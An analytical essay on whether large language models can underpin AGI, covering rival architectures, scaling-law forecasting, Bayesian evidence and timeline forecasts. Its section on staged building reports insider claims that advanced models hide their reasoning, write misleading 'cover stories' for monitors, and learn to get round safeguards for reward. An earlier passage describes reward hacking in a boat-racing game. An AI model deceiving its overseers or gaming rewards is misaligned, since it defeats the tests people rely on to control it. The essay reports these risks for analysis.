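RAND's *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* (Marcellino and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments shouldn't plan only for AGI that comes from ever larger LLMs, because another design might produce it. Three alternatives have attracted most of the attention.

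#### Joint-embedding prediction

LeCun's preferred design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Suppose a video shows a car driving past a tree. A model that predicts every pixel has to guess how each leaf will move, which is impossible and rarely matters. A JEPA first turns each stretch of video into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and predicts the next embedding instead of the next pixels. If f is the network that produces embeddings, P is the predictor, and x and y are the earlier and later stretches, training minimises

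‖P(f(x)) − f(y)‖² + a penalty against collapse

Without the penalty, the network could give everything the same embedding, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. The penalty makes the embeddings differ, so the network does best by keeping what it can predict, such as the car's path, and discarding details about the leaves.

To plan, a system predicts the embedding that each of several possible actions would lead to and picks the action whose predicted embedding is closest to that of its goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2 controls a robot arm in this way. After learning mostly from video, it could use the arm to move objects it had never seen. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that one type of JEPA recovers the hidden variables behind its observations, such as positions and speeds, provided that the world changes according to fixed rules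 with random noise added.

In October, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) published the most direct comparison with LLMs so far, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, summarises their claim that a small, well-fed model represents the world better than an LLM 660 times its size, and quotes an AI influencer's response that LeCun "was right".

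The study measures something much narrower. It takes 1,024 images with captions and finds each caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a text model, and each image's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model called DINOv2. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters scored 0.184, which means it shared about 1.8 of its ten neighbours with the vision model. Qwen2.5-72B, a 72-billion-parameter LLM from 2024, scored 0.154. Chance would give a score of about 0.01.

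The JEPA did well because Balestriero and LeCun trained it to give similar embeddings to different descriptions of the same image, so it had to ignore the wording and keep the scene. A language model learns to predict how a document continues from its beginning, and the two parts share the author's wording as well as the subject. With the same texts and the same size of network, the JEPA needed 1/42 as many training samples as next-token prediction to reach the same score.

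Several details limit what this means for AGI:

- Two of the three descriptions of each web image came from an image captioner built on Llama 3, an LLM. When the researchers used only the original caption and a paraphrase, a comparable score fell from 0.107 to 0.060.
- They tuned the training settings only for the JEPA.
- Their theory doesn't cover JEPAs that predict the results of actions, which are the ones LeCun wants for planning.
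- The score measures agreement with a vision model. It doesn't test reasoning, answering questions or doing a job.

The study is good evidence that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn what scenes have in common, but weak evidence that LLMs are the wrong basis for AGI. Its findings may even help improve LLMs, because developers can add a better objective to an existing model. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) does this with joint-embedding training.

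World models are at an early stage. Oliver Cameron, who runs Odyssey, told Transformer that today's are roughly equivalent to GPT-2. They need far more data to improve, and first-person video of everyday tasks is much harder to collect than text. Google's Genie 3 generates realistic environments from a prompt, but an agent can stay in one for only a few minutes and can do little beyond walking and jumping. World Labs says such systems, including its own, show "what a viewer would see, not what is".

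#### Reinforcement learning without human data

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, is the best example of an AI that learned without imitating anyone. It began with only the rules of chess and random play. In each position it searched ahead, using one output of its neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate the chance of winning. It then trained the network to match the results of the search and the final outcome of the game. A better network made the search stronger, which produced better training data. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, and the same method worked for shogi and Go.

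Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to extend this approach well beyond games, but it has no product yet. This is difficult because chess has a perfect simulator and an indisputable score, and most work has neither. A system trained on a poor substitute for the score can also learn the wrong behavior. In an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, agents learned to drive in circles because that earned more points than finishing the race. Learning from scratch may eventually produce ideas that a system would never get from human text, but so far it has produced superhuman skill only in domains with a clear measure of success.

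#### Hybrids with symbolic reasoning

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with a program that follows explicit rules. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, is one example. Its symbolic engine derives everything that follows from a diagram. If that isn't enough for a proof, a language model adds a point or a line, and the engine runs again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. The next year, LLMs from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without a symbolic engine.

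Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, uses a hybrid system to generate scientific hypotheses. It reports that the system designed a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. A writer and an editor at the publication Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced a similar design. It looked passable to them, but neither is an engineer. Scientists had published on such structures for decades, so the example doesn't show that the symbolic part found an idea an LLM would have missed. Symbolic programs have proved most useful as checkers, and LLM agents already use them that way.

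### Which gaps would rule out language models as the backbone

If larger versions of 2026 systems would still lack something AGI needs, scaling alone can't produce AGI. That gap rules out every version of the backbone claim, including versions with known additions, only if developers can't fill it without putting a different kind of learner at the centre.

| Gap | What would defeat scaling alone | What would defeat every version |
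|---|---|---|
| Physical world | Models need a new source of experience, such as robots or realistic simulations | Token prediction can't learn from that experience, whatever its source |
| Little data | Training needs a new objective to become efficient enough | No added objective works, and a design without an LLM learns far faster |
| Lasting learning | Notes aren't enough, so parameters must keep changing after release | LLMs can't keep changing without losing old skills, and another design can |
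| World model | The LLM needs a separate simulator to consult | A planner built on another model has to do most of the thinking |
| Research judgment | Further scaling leaves judgment near chance | Training LLMs on the long-run results of research doesn't help either |
| Unfamiliar tasks | New tasks keep defeating larger models until developers add something | No LLM-based system can adapt to tasks that people find easy |

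Several things in the middle column are already plausible. Scaling alone is most likely to fail at lasting learning, because making a network bigger doesn't allow its fixed parameters to change. Research judgment is the next most likely failure, because the newer models in Wang's rerun did no better than the older ones, though the test is small. The ARC results are strong evidence against the last row.

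Nothing in the right-hand column has happened yet. To establish any of these entries, a critic would need either a proof that LLMs can't acquire the ability or a rival system that has it and does general work better than an LLM. JEPAs, AlphaZero and the hybrids have each outperformed LLMs at something, but none can yet do the range of desk work that Fable 5.2 attempted at Epoch. It would be much better evidence than any experiment so far if a rival learned a new office job over several months without forgetting its old one, while LLMs with every known addition still failed to do so.

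## Whether the answer can be known before AGI is built

Neither critics nor supporters of LLMs can prove whether a missing ability is out of reach or will come with a larger model. Some researchers admit that they don't know. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, says "it's hard to know what we need" in *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), a collection of researchers' remarks. It may be impossible to find out without building AGI.

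### The argument from building

The idea that the question has to be settled by experiment is as old as the field. Turing (1950) predicted that machines would do well at his imitation game by the end of the century, and wrote that the "only really satisfactory support" for this prediction would come from waiting until then and doing the experiment. Newell and Simon (1975) said in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* that "each new machine that is built is an experiment". Critics of LLMs such as LeCun act as if they agree, since they have founded companies to build their alternatives.

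Applied to LLMs, the argument has three premises. No theory predicts which abilities a model will have at a given prediction error. Small models are a poor guide to what large ones can do. And some strengths and weaknesses appear only once a system is fully trained and has all its tools. If all three are true, neither a critic's reasoning nor a supporter's chart can establish whether a much larger system would be AGI.

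Each model built on the way to AGI is an experiment, so a finished AGI is not the only thing that would count as evidence. Newell and Simon said that nobody needs to build 100 copies of a theorem prover to learn that it fails, because running it a few times and inspecting the program can reveal the flaw. How much we can learn from these intermediate models depends on how far each premise holds.

### From prediction error to ability

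The first premise is mostly right, since the scaling-law formula predicts only error. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that models with the same prediction error have the same abilities if they trained on the same data, even when they differ in size, architecture and tokenizer. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on this result.

This regularity helps in choosing between two designs, because the one that reaches a given error at lower cost also reaches the matching abilities for less. To find out what those abilities are, someone still has to train a model to that error and test it. The regularity also stops holding when the training data change, and leading developers change their data from one model to the next.

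The forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* takes a stronger position. Following the physicist David Deutsch, it compares extrapolating a trend without a theory of its cause to "a belief in magic". This is a fair warning to anyone who predicts AGI's arrival date by extending a trend. But the post also calls the hope of reaching AGI by scaling "forlorn", and being sure of that would also require a theory of what scaling does.

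### Predicting large models from small ones

The second premise is about right for abilities but too pessimistic about error. Lourie and colleagues tested how small models can be and still follow the scaling laws for error. They fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked it on models of 67 to 134 million, and tested it on models of 268 million. GPT-3 is about 650 times larger than the largest model they used.

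The law appeared only when the researchers tried many combinations of training settings, such as how far to shift the parameters at each step. With 4 or 16 combinations at each model size, they found no usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, and larger models are less sensitive. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best error, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

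Predictions far beyond the data were much worse. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, each time to a separate sample of 128 runs. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because they implied very different values for the error that would remain in an infinitely large model.

Their comparison of two versions of the transformer shows how this can change a forecast. The versions differ in where they place normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range. If each version is assumed to have its own remaining error, the extrapolated curves cross and the version that starts out behind eventually wins. If both are assumed to have the same remaining error, it never catches up. Both assumptions fit the test data about equally well, so the same experiments support opposite predictions about very large models. A forecast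 of whether LLMs or a rival design will win at the scale of AGI has far more room for error, since these two versions differ in only one detail of one architecture.

Scores on particular tasks are even harder to predict. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes reliable prediction of task performance as an unsolved problem, despite many attempts. Multiple-choice tests are a partial exception. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers trained a "ladder" of small models and used it to predict a larger model's results. The predictions were good when the test scored the probabilities the model gave to each choice.

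#### What a training budget buys

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected results for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they drew an S-shaped curve of score against pretraining compute, with 98% of the models on or below it. The curve shows roughly the best score that models have reached with a given amount of compute. At 10²⁴ operations, a little more than Chinchilla used, the curves give 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on difficult science questions.

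They then fitted the curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next three months. On four of the six benchmarks, at most about 4% of the new models scored above the curve, compared with the intended 2%.

This result is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. A flat line, drawn without regard to compute, also did fairly well, missing the intended share by 3.6 points on average across the benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues compared only models within the range of compute that both periods covered, to avoid extrapolation. Their test shows that a company can estimate how well models trained with a familiar amount of compute will perform next quarter, but not that anyone can predict how well models trained with 100 times more will perform.

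Mathematics did not follow this pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best mathematics score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, the broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it rose from 15% to 52%. Part of the rise probably came from training on more text, but a forecast for mathematics based on size alone would have been badly wrong. They also warn that a new kind of training recipe or architecture could raise the scores possible on a fixed budget.

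They also reduced the six scores to three underlying factors and found that only the main one clearly rose with compute, which may explain why overall progress looks smoother than progress on any one task. Compute is therefore a better predictor of a model's general ability than of its particular strengths. This is a problem for forecasts of AGI, because under the stricter definitions a system that lacks even one ability does not qualify.

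### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if they seemed to appear abruptly above a certain model size, such as multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples. If abilities do arrive this way, a small model's failure is weak evidence that a larger one will fail. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how the abilities were scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how jumps in accuracy disappear when researchers plot a smoother measure, such as the probability the model gives to each correct token.

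Suppose, for example, that an answer has ten tokens, the test gives credit only if all ten are right, and the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column improves steadily. In the second, the model seems to have no ability at all until it suddenly has a lot.

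This explanation probably accounts for many of the reported jumps, but not all. Lourie and colleagues say that choosing the measure carefully reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it, and *Revisiting the Scaling Properties* mentions evidence of real breaks at particular levels of prediction error.

Where Schaeffer's argument applies, it helps forecasters by giving them a smooth measure to extrapolate. But they can use that measure only if they already have the correct answer. An unreleased Claude model has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Nobody could have tracked the probability earlier models gave to each token of that proof, because nobody had the proof. Many of the abilities that matter most for AGI are like this, and the first sign of progress on them may be a complete success.

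### What appears only in the complete system

The third premise also has some support. Zhang and colleagues found that on knowledge tests, pretrained models score close to the best that later training achieves, but they score far below it on mathematics and instruction following. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would therefore seriously underestimate the finished one. The harness adds uncertainty too, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra showed.

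Weaknesses can appear with scale too. Larger models did worse on 12 of the 204 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) describes problems on which larger models did worse than smaller ones until the researchers made them answer briefly. The cause was the prompting rather than a basic limit on what the models could do. So testing the complete system is necessary, but a failure still has to be explained, because it may come from the network, the training, the harness or just the wording of the request.

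### Popper's argument about future knowledge

Karl Popper made a more general argument against prediction in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. He thought the claim about predicting knowledge was convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A person who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. Popper also gave a formal proof, and credited its technique to a personal communication from Turing in about 1950. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, vmasrani quotes Popper at length and applies his argument to forecasts of advanced AI.

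If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, Popper's argument implies that nobody can describe that idea now. The argument doesn't rule out estimating the odds that somebody will find it, just as an insurer can set a premium without knowing which houses will burn down next year.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates the chance of another breakthrough using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If T years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than another t years is roughly T/(T + t). About nine years have passed since the transformer, so the chance of an equally large advance within the next three is roughly 1 − 9/12, or 25%. The essay dates deep learning to sixteen years ago, which gives a 25% chance of an advance that large within about five years.

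These figures are very rough. Each depends on a single interval and assumes that nothing is special about the present, although far more people and money now go into AI research than in 2017. The next big advance might also be useless for AGI. But the calculation uses no information about what the advance will be, so Popper's argument doesn't apply to it.

Popper also limited his own argument by allowing predictions that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions", and a scaling law has this form. The researcher Max Daniel similarly compares AI forecasts to climate projections. vmasrani replies that AI forecasts, unlike climate projections, rest on trends rather than physical laws, and that trends stop. A 2025 essay in Fortune likewise calls scaling laws "mere observations that might not hold forever".

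The complaint is correct, and it justifies wide margins on any forecast far outside the tested range, but it doesn't justify giving up on forecasting. A developer can test whether a curve still holds by training the next model, which is far less demanding than building AGI.

### Why failure settles less than success

A success would be more informative than a failure. Goncalves (2020) interprets Turing as proposing an existential hypothesis, that a thinking machine exists or will exist. One example proves such a claim, but no number of failures refutes it, since the next attempt might succeed. Turing made a similar point about the search for laws of human behaviour when he wrote that he knew of no circumstances in which people could say, "We have searched enough."

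Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, gives a more exact version. Suppose a company has a budget B, g is the expected score of the system it builds, and Q* is the best expected score that any possible use of the same budget could achieve. Then

Q*(B) ≥ g

If the system scores 80%, then at least 80% is achievable, apart from measurement error. If it scores 20%, the best achievable score with the same budget could be anything from 20% to 100%, because a different training method or harness might have done better. The builders can also ask for a larger budget.

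Newell and Simon's own hypothesis was hard to refute for the same reason. They proposed that a physical symbol system, meaning a machine that stores and manipulates symbols, has everything it needs for general intelligence. But they claimed this only for systems "of sufficient size" that were organised in the right way, so any program that failed could have been too small or badly organised. Half a century later nobody has refuted the hypothesis, and most researchers have moved on to neural networks. If LLMs stop improving, the dispute about them will probably end the same way, with funding and researchers moving to other approaches.

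However, the problem affects some claims much more than others. No result could disprove the claim that LLMs could become AGI at some size. But the claim that an LLM will do most of the thinking in the *first* AGI would be false if a different design got there first. Claims with a budget and a deadline, such as that an LLM trained with 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030 will be able to do any desk job, can also be disproved. Supporters who want a failed prediction to count as evidence should state the size, date and test before training begins.

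Success wouldn't settle everything either. People would still argue about whether the system met the definition of AGI, as they already do about GPT-6 Astra. An AGI built around an LLM would show that LLMs are enough when combined with whatever else went into the system. People would have to examine how it was built to learn whether scaling alone had been enough, and its success wouldn't prove that other designs couldn't have worked.

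### Evidence that should change people's minds

People can change their minds before there is proof. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* recommends following progress on six problems instead of question-and-answer benchmarks: hierarchical planning (breaking a task into nested smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. This is sensible, but according to the post, progress has to be judged qualitatively for now, so each side can see what it expects. Reliability, at least, is easy to measure. Some work requires 99.999% success, according to the post, and a system that succeeds 90% of the time would have to cut its failures by a factor of 10,000 to reach that.

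Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change a forecast. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance, or odds of 3 to 2, that an LLM will do most of the thinking in the first AGI. If a new result is twice as likely if they're right as if they're wrong, the odds double to 3 to 1, or 75%. Nobody has measured such ratios for AGI, so those below are rough judgments.

| Result | How much likelier if the view is right (or wrong) | 60% becomes |
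|---|---|---|
| LLMs reach the top score on another automatically scored benchmark | 1.1 times (right) | 62% |
| A developer forecasts dozens of specific abilities from small models, and a model with 100 times the compute matches the forecasts | 1.5 times (right) | 69% |
| For two years, work that people score by hand improves as fast as work that programs score | 2 times (right) | 75% |
| An LLM beats experts at predicting which research proposals will succeed, in a large test with known outcomes | 2 times (right) | 75% |
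| An LLM agent does an ordinary office job for a year, learning new skills without losing old ones | 4 times (right) | 86% |
| One company's largest training run disappoints | 1.2 times (wrong) | 56% |
| At several companies, prediction error keeps falling for two generations of models but hand-scored work stops improving | 3 times (wrong) | 33% |
| A system without an LLM does a wide range of desk work better than the best LLM | 6 times (wrong) | 20% |

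Another high benchmark score should barely change estimates of whether large language models can be the basis of AGI, because most critics expect it too. A single disappointing training run is also weak evidence, since a company can make mistakes with a sound method. Disappointing results at several companies for two generations of models would be stronger evidence, because the companies are much less likely to all make the same mistake for that long.

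The ratios can't simply be multiplied, because one improvement may cause several of these results. For example, better long-term learning could help an agent both keep its office job and improve at hand-scored work. Treating the two results as independent would multiply the odds by eight and raise the probability from 60% to 92%, which would be too confident.

### Building in stages

Building AGI to learn the answer is risky because the system that settles the question may be dangerous. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that recent advances had made internal models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

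A compromise would be to build in stages, with rules set in advance for when to stop. If each stage used four times the compute of the one before, which is about a year's growth at the recent pace, training a full model at every earlier stage would add only about a third to the compute used by the last one (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on). If each stage only doubled the compute, the earlier stages would together use about as much as the last. Smaller steps are safer because forecasts are most reliable near the data, but they use more compute in total.

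A stopping rule could cover specific dangers, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, but it should also cover surprises. Before each stage, the developers would publish the abilities they expected the new model to have, and they would stop if it exceeded their forecast by more than a set margin. A large surprise would show that they no longer understood what the next stage might produce, even if the new model had done nothing harmful.

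The rules would have to apply to training as well as release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Stopping rules also depend on tests that a capable model might defeat. According to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Reinforcement learning can make this worse by rewarding a model for getting around a safeguard when that raises its score. A model could therefore pass a test it should have failed. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If that's right, staged building works only while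 models are weak enough for the tests to be trustworthy, so the early stages matter most.

Stopping would also leave the original question open, because critics could say LLMs had reached their limit, while supporters could say LLMs had been one stage away from AGI.

### What the builders learn first

The other drawback is that the builders see the results before anyone else. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that recent breakthroughs have shocked their own researchers. Most of the evidence about what LLMs lack, including Epoch AI's tests of office work, comes from released models, so the unreleased ones may already lack a weakness that outsiders measured in November.

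Mills also says that the internal models have not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. That is a much higher standard than most definitions of AGI set, so the statement doesn't rule out that one of the models already meets a weaker definition.

Outsiders have reason to be cautious about such reports. The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" doesn't tell readers how the models scored on any test. Worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a journalist. The companies can also benefit from a reputation for extraordinary models, and Anthropic has an added reason to want one now that it has public shareholders.

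Most of what becomes public is spectacular. Mills' examples are the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical results and the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. These show what unreleased models can do at their best or worst. They are weak evidence of whether such a model could do an office job for a year, which would be more informative about AGI. OpenAI's decision to publish its prediction errors helps a little, but outsiders can't work out from those errors what a model can do. The companies could already have run some of the tests in the table above without outsiders knowing the results.

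## How uncertain the arrival date of AGI is

Nobody can yet prove whether language models will be enough to reach AGI, so a sensible forecast spreads its probability over many years. Forecasters call this spread a timeline. Headlines usually reduce it to a single year, which leaves out most of the forecast.

### The most likely year, the median and the interval

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the team behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. His own forecast in early 2026, which the philosopher Toby Ord describes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, was much less definite than the scenario's title suggests. The forecast was for AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely single year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His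 median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on each side, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

The three figures differ because the distribution is lopsided. AGI can't arrive in the past, so the early half of the probability falls within a few years, while the late half can stretch over decades. Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, with a 28% chance of AGI arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% in all later terms combined. The next term is the most likely, but there is a 65% chance that AGI arrives in some other term.

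Confusing a forecaster's most likely year with his median can make him seem to have changed his mind more than he has. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing *AI 2027*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the scenario in 2027 because that was still his most likely year. By January 2026 his median had moved about two and a half years further, to December 2030. Several newspapers then compared his old most likely year with newer figures of a different kind, which AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes.

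People who share a forecasting model can still disagree widely about how likely late dates are. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each forecast the date of Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
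|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' 10% dates are within five months of each other, and their 90% dates are 40 years apart. All three can see the present trend and where it would soon lead if it continued, but they differ more on how likely the trend is to break. The fuller text of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that Halstead's model gave nearly a 90% chance by January 2035, which he cut to 80%, partly to allow for unforeseen problems.

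### What forecasters expected in late 2026

Many people revised their timelines in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) concluded that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but thought some people were revising their timelines too much.

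Other forecasts come from interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brings together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects slower progress. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel defends his own forecast. *我们距离RSI还有多远* (张) reports Patel's discussion with Schulman and two other researchers.

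| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What would have to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, median 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Ord (Forethought) | Early 2026 | AI could take over if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
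| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | AI surpasses the best human AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Erdil (Patel) | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Erdil (Patel) | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
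| Kokotajlo (Patel) | November 2026 | The same | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |
| Christiano (Patel) | November 2026 | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Schulman (张) | September 2026 | AI beats top experts at all work done on a computer | Perhaps 3 to 4 years away |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site (Negele and colleagues) | Late 2024 | AGI, including general robotics | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2031 |

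The LEAP experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they give an 80% chance. Multiplying their probabilities for each date by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance therefore reaches 50% sometime in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine the median answers to two questions, which may come from different people.

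The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 research staff from policy think tanks among the panel's experts. The economists and policy researchers may know less than developers about the next model, but more about why new technology often takes longer than its inventors expect.

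Some of the forecasts that put AGI soonest are conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development, though they also argue that companies urgently should. If companies did, AGI could arrive much later without the forecast having been wrong.

### Where the spread comes from

#### The definition

The forecasts in the table concern different events. Mowshowitz points out that people use "timelines" for the time until AI has certain abilities, until it changes the physical world, until it runs AI research without people, or until humans can no longer change the outcome. The first and last of these could be years apart. Metaculus includes robotics in its definition of AGI, while the LEAP panel excludes physical work but sets a limit on cost.

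The LEAP definition is also inconsistent, because the text and the footnote of the institute's summary differ on which people the AI must beat. Panellists probably answered the more detailed version in the text, but using the footnote's version instead could shift the median by an unknown number of years.

The definition of AGI matters more to a forecast as the expected date gets closer. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can usefully ask when they will reach it, but once the mist starts to thicken, they can't agree on whether they are inside. In 2020, when AGI seemed about 50 years away, it hardly mattered if two definitions gave dates two years apart, but that gap is as long as the whole wait for a forecaster who now expects AGI in 2028.

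#### The wording of the question

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and the median answer was 2116.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. The median date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Respondents may have pictured a list of abstract skills when they read "task", and a nurse or a judge when they read "occupation". They may also have thought about when society would allow the change, although the question was about feasibility. The change in wording moved the median by more than five times the 13-year gap between 2027 and Erdil's 2040.

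#### AI that speeds up AI research

Erdil and Kokotajlo trace most of their disagreement to how much AI progress would speed up if AI systems took over the research while the supply of chips stopped growing. Better systems would find better algorithms, which would produce still better systems. If this loop is strong, it might deliver ten years of progress in six months. It would soon fade if each discovery made the next one much harder, or if researchers needed more chips to test their ideas. Erdil puts the chance of a strong loop in the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

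The August forecasts for Automated Coder show how much depends on measuring AI's present contribution. A simple version of the model assumes that the extra speed AI gives programmers grows exponentially. If AI makes them u times as fast today, and u − 1 doubles every d months, the number of months until they are U times as fast is

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. But the sources he considered disagreed about u. A METR study had found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was an underestimate. Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them 4 times as fast on average.

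| AI's present speed-up | Doubling time of the extra speed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 times | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

So uncertainty about the present alone can move the date by three years, even if everyone accepts the formula and the same threshold.

METR's November report changed the estimates sharply. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then used several methods to estimate when AI would surpass the best human AI researchers. Most of the estimates fell in 2027. One version of the full model gave February 2027, while a projection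 from staff reports gave mid-2028. The methods agree fairly well, but several rely on data from the same company over the same few months, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the size of the effect. A company whose researchers become more productive will probably give them more computing power for experiments, and doubling that power could by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli also doubts the staff reports. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues. Tadepalli calculates that this answer implies AI makes researchers 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast. He expects the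 true effect to be somewhat larger.

Ten years of progress at the old speed would take just under six years at 1.7 times that speed, and about nine at 1.1 times. Tadepalli's more basic objection is that an AI that excels at AI research might still be unable to do other jobs, because it might need data from law, medicine or management that it can't get inside a data centre, however capable it is. METR's report doesn't test whether an AI could move from AI research to other jobs, so it gives people who expect a long delay at that step little reason to shorten their estimate.

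#### Whether language models suffice

The dispute about LLMs has a large effect on the date too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 if LLMs can be its backbone, and a 10% chance if they can't. If q is the probability that they can, the total chance is

0.7q + 0.1(1 − q)

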